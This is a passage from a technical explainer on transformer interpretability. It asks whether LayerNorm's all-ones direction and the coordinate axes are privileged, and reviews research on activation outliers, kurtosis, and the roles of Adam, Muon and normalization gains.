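| LayerNorm | Those that keep **1** on its own line | Reordering coordinates and reversing all the signs together |

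For d = 3, the last column gives 48 transformations for RMSNorm and 12 for LayerNorm. The RMSNorm result requires that no two coordinates have the same gain in every layer, since otherwise the model could still be rotated in the plane of those two coordinates. Sweeney checked five public RMSNorm models and found no such pair.

With gains, neither normalization allows any continuous rotation, and mean subtraction removes only the freedom to reverse the signs of coordinates separately. It removes that freedom because reversing one coordinate's sign changes more than the mean's sign, which is all that reversing every coordinate changes. When Sweeney reversed signs independently in GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, the output scores changed by about 106. Allowed changes of coordinates changed the scores by at most 0.00013 across the seven models tested.

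These restrictions depend on how the model stores its weights. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, 2025) folded the centering and the gain into neighboring layers. The stream can then rotate freely within the mean-zero subspace, as long as the weights that read and write it rotate to match. They used this freedom to align independently trained GPT-2 models so closely that interpolating between their weights caused little or no increase in loss.

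Folding also allows rotations that move **1**. If such a rotation sends **1**/√d to the first coordinate axis, the stream's first coordinate is always zero and the mean of its coordinates is no longer special. A d-dimensional stream still has an unread dimension after any change of coordinates, but that dimension need not lie along **1**.

### A privileged direction that no layer reads

The best reason to look for features along **1** is that GPT-2 XL's component there is far larger than expected by chance. Also, if the raw stream's mean were higher for computer code than for prose, a probe (a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from the model's activations) could separate the two using the mean alone.

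But a pre-norm LayerNorm model could not use this difference, so the probe would have found information in the stream that has no effect on what the model does.

Calling a direction "privileged" usually implies that a model tends to represent information along it. LayerNorm makes **1** special in the opposite way, because mean subtraction removes the component along **1** from every layer's input. The direction can still be useful. For example, an attention query along **1** gives every token the same weight.

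A particular RMSNorm model might have a feature along **1**, and its layers could read it. But nothing in RMSNorm's formula favors **1** over any other direction, and the measured angles give no sign that models favor it. Of the two normalizations, only LayerNorm singles out **1** in pre-norm transformers, and it does so by removing the component along **1** before the layers can read it.

### Why centering does not single out the coordinate axes

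The mean of a vector's coordinates depends on the choice of axes, so LayerNorm might seem to favor the standard ones. Rotating the residual stream can change LayerNorm's output if the direction that mean subtraction removes isn't rotated with it.

However, many other sets of axes give exactly the same mean. Each standard axis makes an angle with **1** whose cosine is 1/√d (54.7° for d = 3 and 87.9° for d = 768). Rotating all the axes together about **1** preserves this angle and keeps the axes perpendicular to each other. The unit vectors along the rotated axes still add up to **1**. The sum of a vector's coordinates is its dot product with the sum of these unit vectors, so the mean stays the same.

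For d = 3, turning the standard axes by 60° gives

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3).

The vector (3, 0, 0) has coordinates (2, −1, 2) along these axes. Their mean is 1 and the vector's length is 3, the same as in the standard axes. Applying LayerNorm's formula to (2, −1, 2) and converting the result back to the standard axes gives the same answer as applying it to (3, 0, 0).

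Centering therefore doesn't favor the standard axes over any of these rotated versions, even though it singles out the all-ones direction. Any preference for the standard axes must come from something else, such as the gains or training.

Centering also does little to prevent large values on single coordinates. If a d-dimensional vector has only one nonzero coordinate, subtracting the mean removes 1/d of its squared length, which is less than 0.1% at d = 1,280.

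### The 2023 outlier experiments

Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers have values up to 20 times as large as those of any other coordinate. This is anomalous because, if the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should usually spread over many coordinates, each with about 1/√d of its size. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues tested whether LayerNorm was responsible.

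Their model had 200 million parameters and d = 1,280. They first counted values above 6 in absolute size and found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that reached this level somewhere in the test text. To avoid depending on a threshold, they then used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a single vector x, it is

(1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / σ⁴.

A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space, or of a sum of such directions, behave like samples from a Gaussian. If features point in random directions, the average kurtosis should therefore be about 3. One extreme coordinate can raise a vector's kurtosis a lot. A vector of 1,280 coordinates has a kurtosis of about 74 if 1,279 of them are typical Gaussian values with standard deviation 1 and the other is 20.

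The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3 in most layers. After a random rotation, the same activations had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, so the heavy tails depended on the standard axes. High kurtosis shows that the axes are special, but they could still be special if the kurtosis were 3, because features that align with the axes could have Gaussian values.

Kurtosis also can't detect anything along **1**, because its formula subtracts the mean. A model could have a huge component along **1** and still have a kurtosis of 3. The test can reveal privileged axes but not a privileged all-ones direction.

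To test whether LayerNorm caused the outliers, Elhage and colleagues trained a model without mean subtraction and with one learned scale in place of the separate gains. This normalization commutes with every rotation. The model performed as well as the original, and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed, so neither mean subtraction nor the separate gains were necessary for the outliers.

They next considered rounding errors, which also depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the trained model's weights hardly changed its loss. They then trained one model with the same fixed random rotation wherever a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream, and another with a different fixed rotation for each read and write. Both performed about as well as the original.

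In both models, the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But when the shared-rotation model's activations were rotated back into the coordinates the layers compute in, the heavy tails reappeared at roughly their original strength. With independent rotations, the tails in those coordinates were small. The outliers therefore seemed to develop when all the layers computed in the same coordinates.

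Adam was the most likely remaining cause, because it adjusts each weight separately and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved this, and they never trained the model with a different optimizer.

### How Adam depends on the axes

Suppose the gradient is (3, 4). Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction. In its first step, Adam divides each entry by its absolute value, so it moves opposite to (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), gradient descent still takes the same step, written in the new coordinates. Adam now moves opposite to the first new axis, which is the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates, not (1, 1).

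*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that a general rotation affects Adam's path in this way, but reordering coordinates or reversing their signs does not. Reorderings and sign reversals are also the transformations that RMSNorm allows with its gains in place. No rotation of the kind studied affects the path of gradient descent in this way. The same is true of Muon, which sets all the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's momentum to 1 instead of rescaling entries one by one.

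Singh trained copies of a transformer whose query and key matrices differed only by a rotation, so the copies computed the same function at the start. They stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent, but Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. This confirms that Adam depends on the choice of coordinates, but it doesn't show that Adam causes outliers in the residual stream, because the rotation acted inside the attention heads.

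In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Adam needed about a sixteenth as many steps to reach the same loss.

This is direct evidence that changing the optimizer can prevent outliers, although it comes from one very small model. Gradient descent is so slow that repeating the comparison at a larger scale would take too much compute, so later researchers have mostly used Muon.

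### Larger models and other optimizers

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Its excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. Besides switching to the Muon optimizer, they replaced RMSNorm's separate gains with a single scale and added a learned matrix after the embeddings to spread large values over many coordinates.

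The other changes seem to matter. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) compares 1.4-billion-parameter models after 100 billion tokens of training and reports that Muon alone did not remove enough of the outliers, while the full recipe eliminated them. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARO* that many Muon training runs still use Adam for the embeddings and the output layer, which may be one reason. Separate gains could also amplify particular coordinates.

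A less extreme comparison points the same way. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) measures how evenly an activation vector x spreads over its coordinates with

(|x₁| + ... + |x_d|) / (√d · ‖x‖).

This equals 1 when all the coordinates have the same size, as in **1**, and 1/√d when only one is nonzero. Activations were much more concentrated on a few coordinates in models trained with AdamW than in those trained with Muon.

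In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) found that the coordinates that become extremely large at one token, often the first, differ between training runs. In three Pythia-410M models trained with different random seeds, the three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in one model, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first of these models, the three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. If the architecture favored particular coordinates, the same ones should have become outliers in every run.

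This fits the symmetry of LayerNorm, which treats all coordinates alike. Training makes some of them special, but which ones is a matter of chance. McClendon and colleagues also measured how strongly the loss pushed the weights behind these coordinates to keep growing. The raw push was about a hundredth of what was needed to offset weight decay, but it was large enough after Adam's rescaling.

### Why Adam may not be the whole explanation

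Adam can explain why large values lie on coordinate axes, but not why a model needs large values. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that outliers help a model control the scale of its other activations. One very large coordinate makes RMSNorm shrink all the others, much as a large mean does. The model can then give the large coordinate a tiny gain, such as 0.006 where a typical gain is about 1, so that the coordinate has little direct effect on the next layer.

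They tested this by changing a 2-billion-parameter model and training each version on 120 billion tokens.

| Version | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention and RMSNorm | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Gate added to attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gates added to attention and RMSNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations clipped at 100 | – | Training failed |
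| Normalization replaced with a tanh function | 73 | 2.216 |

A gate multiplies activations by learned factors that depend on the input, so the model can rescale them without outliers. Adding gates reduced the largest activation by more than 90% and slightly improved the loss with the same optimizer. Clipping the outliers made the loss worse or stopped training. The tanh version also removed most outliers, but it needed a much lower learning rate, so the missing outliers are not the only cause of its poor loss.

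*S2D* (2026) reviews the evidence about Adam and concludes instead that extreme sizes are mostly artifacts of optimization. One of its arguments is that rotating a model's coordinates removes the outliers without reducing performance. In *QuaRot* (2024), for example, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues used such a rotation to run a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model with 4-bit numbers while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks.

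Rotation doesn't settle the disagreement, however, because it spreads a large component over many coordinates without shortening it, so RMSNorm still divides by the same number. These results show that a model does not need its large component to lie on a coordinate axis, but they leave open whether it could do without the component.

The gains may be another reason for alignment with the axes. A large component would shrink the rest of the vector by the same amount whatever its direction, but a single gain can suppress that component only if it lies on one coordinate. This can't be the full explanation either, since the 2023 model without separate gains also had outliers.

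*TWEO* (2025) traces outliers to the MLP weights. An MLP layer writes a very large value to a coordinate when the corresponding row of its output matrix lines up with a direction that its input matrix strongly amplifies. In one trained layer, the value calculated from the weights was 884, and the actual outlier was 880. This explains how the weights produce an outlier, but not why training arrives at those weights. Adam could be part of the reason, so the account is compatible with the evidence that Adam contributes to outliers.

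### Special axes beyond outliers

A coordinate can be special without having unusually large values. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) asked whether individual coordinates respond to text in similar ways in different models. They matched each coordinate of one model to the coordinate of another that correlated with it most strongly on some sentences, then measured the pair's correlation on other sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's activations.

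The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes also matched linguistic features better than the rotated axes did. These features included whether a sentence was grammatical and how pleasant a word's meaning was. But a rotation chosen to maximize the match did far better than the original axes, so the researchers call the axes "partially canonical".

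Mean subtraction is unlikely to cause the advantage of the original axes. The advantage appeared in GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, but also in Llama and Qwen models, which use RMSNorm and so don't subtract the mean. In Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, it averaged 0.003 before training, which was not clearly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. If it followed from LayerNorm's formula alone, it should have been present before training.

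de Varda and colleagues suggest Adam as one possible source. If it leads a stream coordinate to get most of its input from a few MLP neurons, the coordinate could take on their responses. MLP neurons have a privileged basis by design, because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. The researchers did not train the same models with another optimizer to test this.

Transformers don't seem to need special axes to train well. Gong and colleagues describe Muon and related optimizers as taking Adam-like steps in rotated coordinates, where the rotation depends on the gradient. Their own optimizer, which also rotates the gradient, trained models about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' view that special axes are a side effect of training rather than a requirement. Adam itself may still benefit from some choices of axes, since Singh cites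 a 2025 finding that it trains transformers less well when the weights are randomly rotated.

### What "privileged" should mean

Researchers do not agree on when to call a direction or basis privileged. The rotation argument of 2021 concerns the architecture, and whether the model would compute the same function in other coordinates. The kurtosis test is statistical and measures whether activations look different along the standard axes. de Varda and colleagues separate two further meanings, neither of which implies the other. An axis may be privileged because independently trained models develop similar ones, or because it matches a feature that people can interpret.

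In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Guda argues that researchers should call a direction privileged only if it is at least statistically distinct from the rest of the residual stream, and that a stronger case also needs a link to the model's behavior. Guda applies this standard to the output matrix's direction for the token a model predicts, and calls it a privileged anchor but not a privileged basis, because it is a single direction and changes with the prediction.

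To test the link with behavior, Guda removed the prediction direction, ordered the remaining directions by how much activations varied along them, and scrambled different groups while models generated text. Scrambling the group with the most variation changed the output after 1.2 tokens on average, compared with 22.9 for random directions. Guda acknowledges that the random directions are an imperfect control and that no one has tried anchoring the analysis to tokens the model did not predict. High-variance directions might affect the output most regardless of which token served as the anchor.

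The answer for **1** depends on which of these meanings one adopts.

| Test for a privileged direction | **1** in a pre-norm LayerNorm model | **1** in an RMSNorm model |
|---|---|---|
| The normalization formula treats it differently | Yes | No |
| The difference remains after folding and rotation | There is still one unread dimension, but it can lie in any direction | No |
| Its share of the raw stream is unusual | Clearly in GPT-2 XL, with weaker evidence in four other models | Smaller than chance in two Llama models, for unclear reasons |
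| Activations vary unusually along it after normalization, before the gain | Yes, the variation is exactly zero | No good evidence |
| Independent models have similar values along it | Untested | Untested |
| Changing the component affects predictions | No, apart from rounding | Generally yes, as for other directions |

The direction **1** meets the minimum requirement for being privileged in Guda's post, since in a LayerNorm model no other fixed direction is guaranteed to have zero variance after centering. It also has a reliable link to behavior, because changing the component along **1** predictably does nothing. A definition based on statistical difference and predictable effects therefore includes a direction that no layer uses. To exclude it, the definition must also require that changing the component can alter the model's output.
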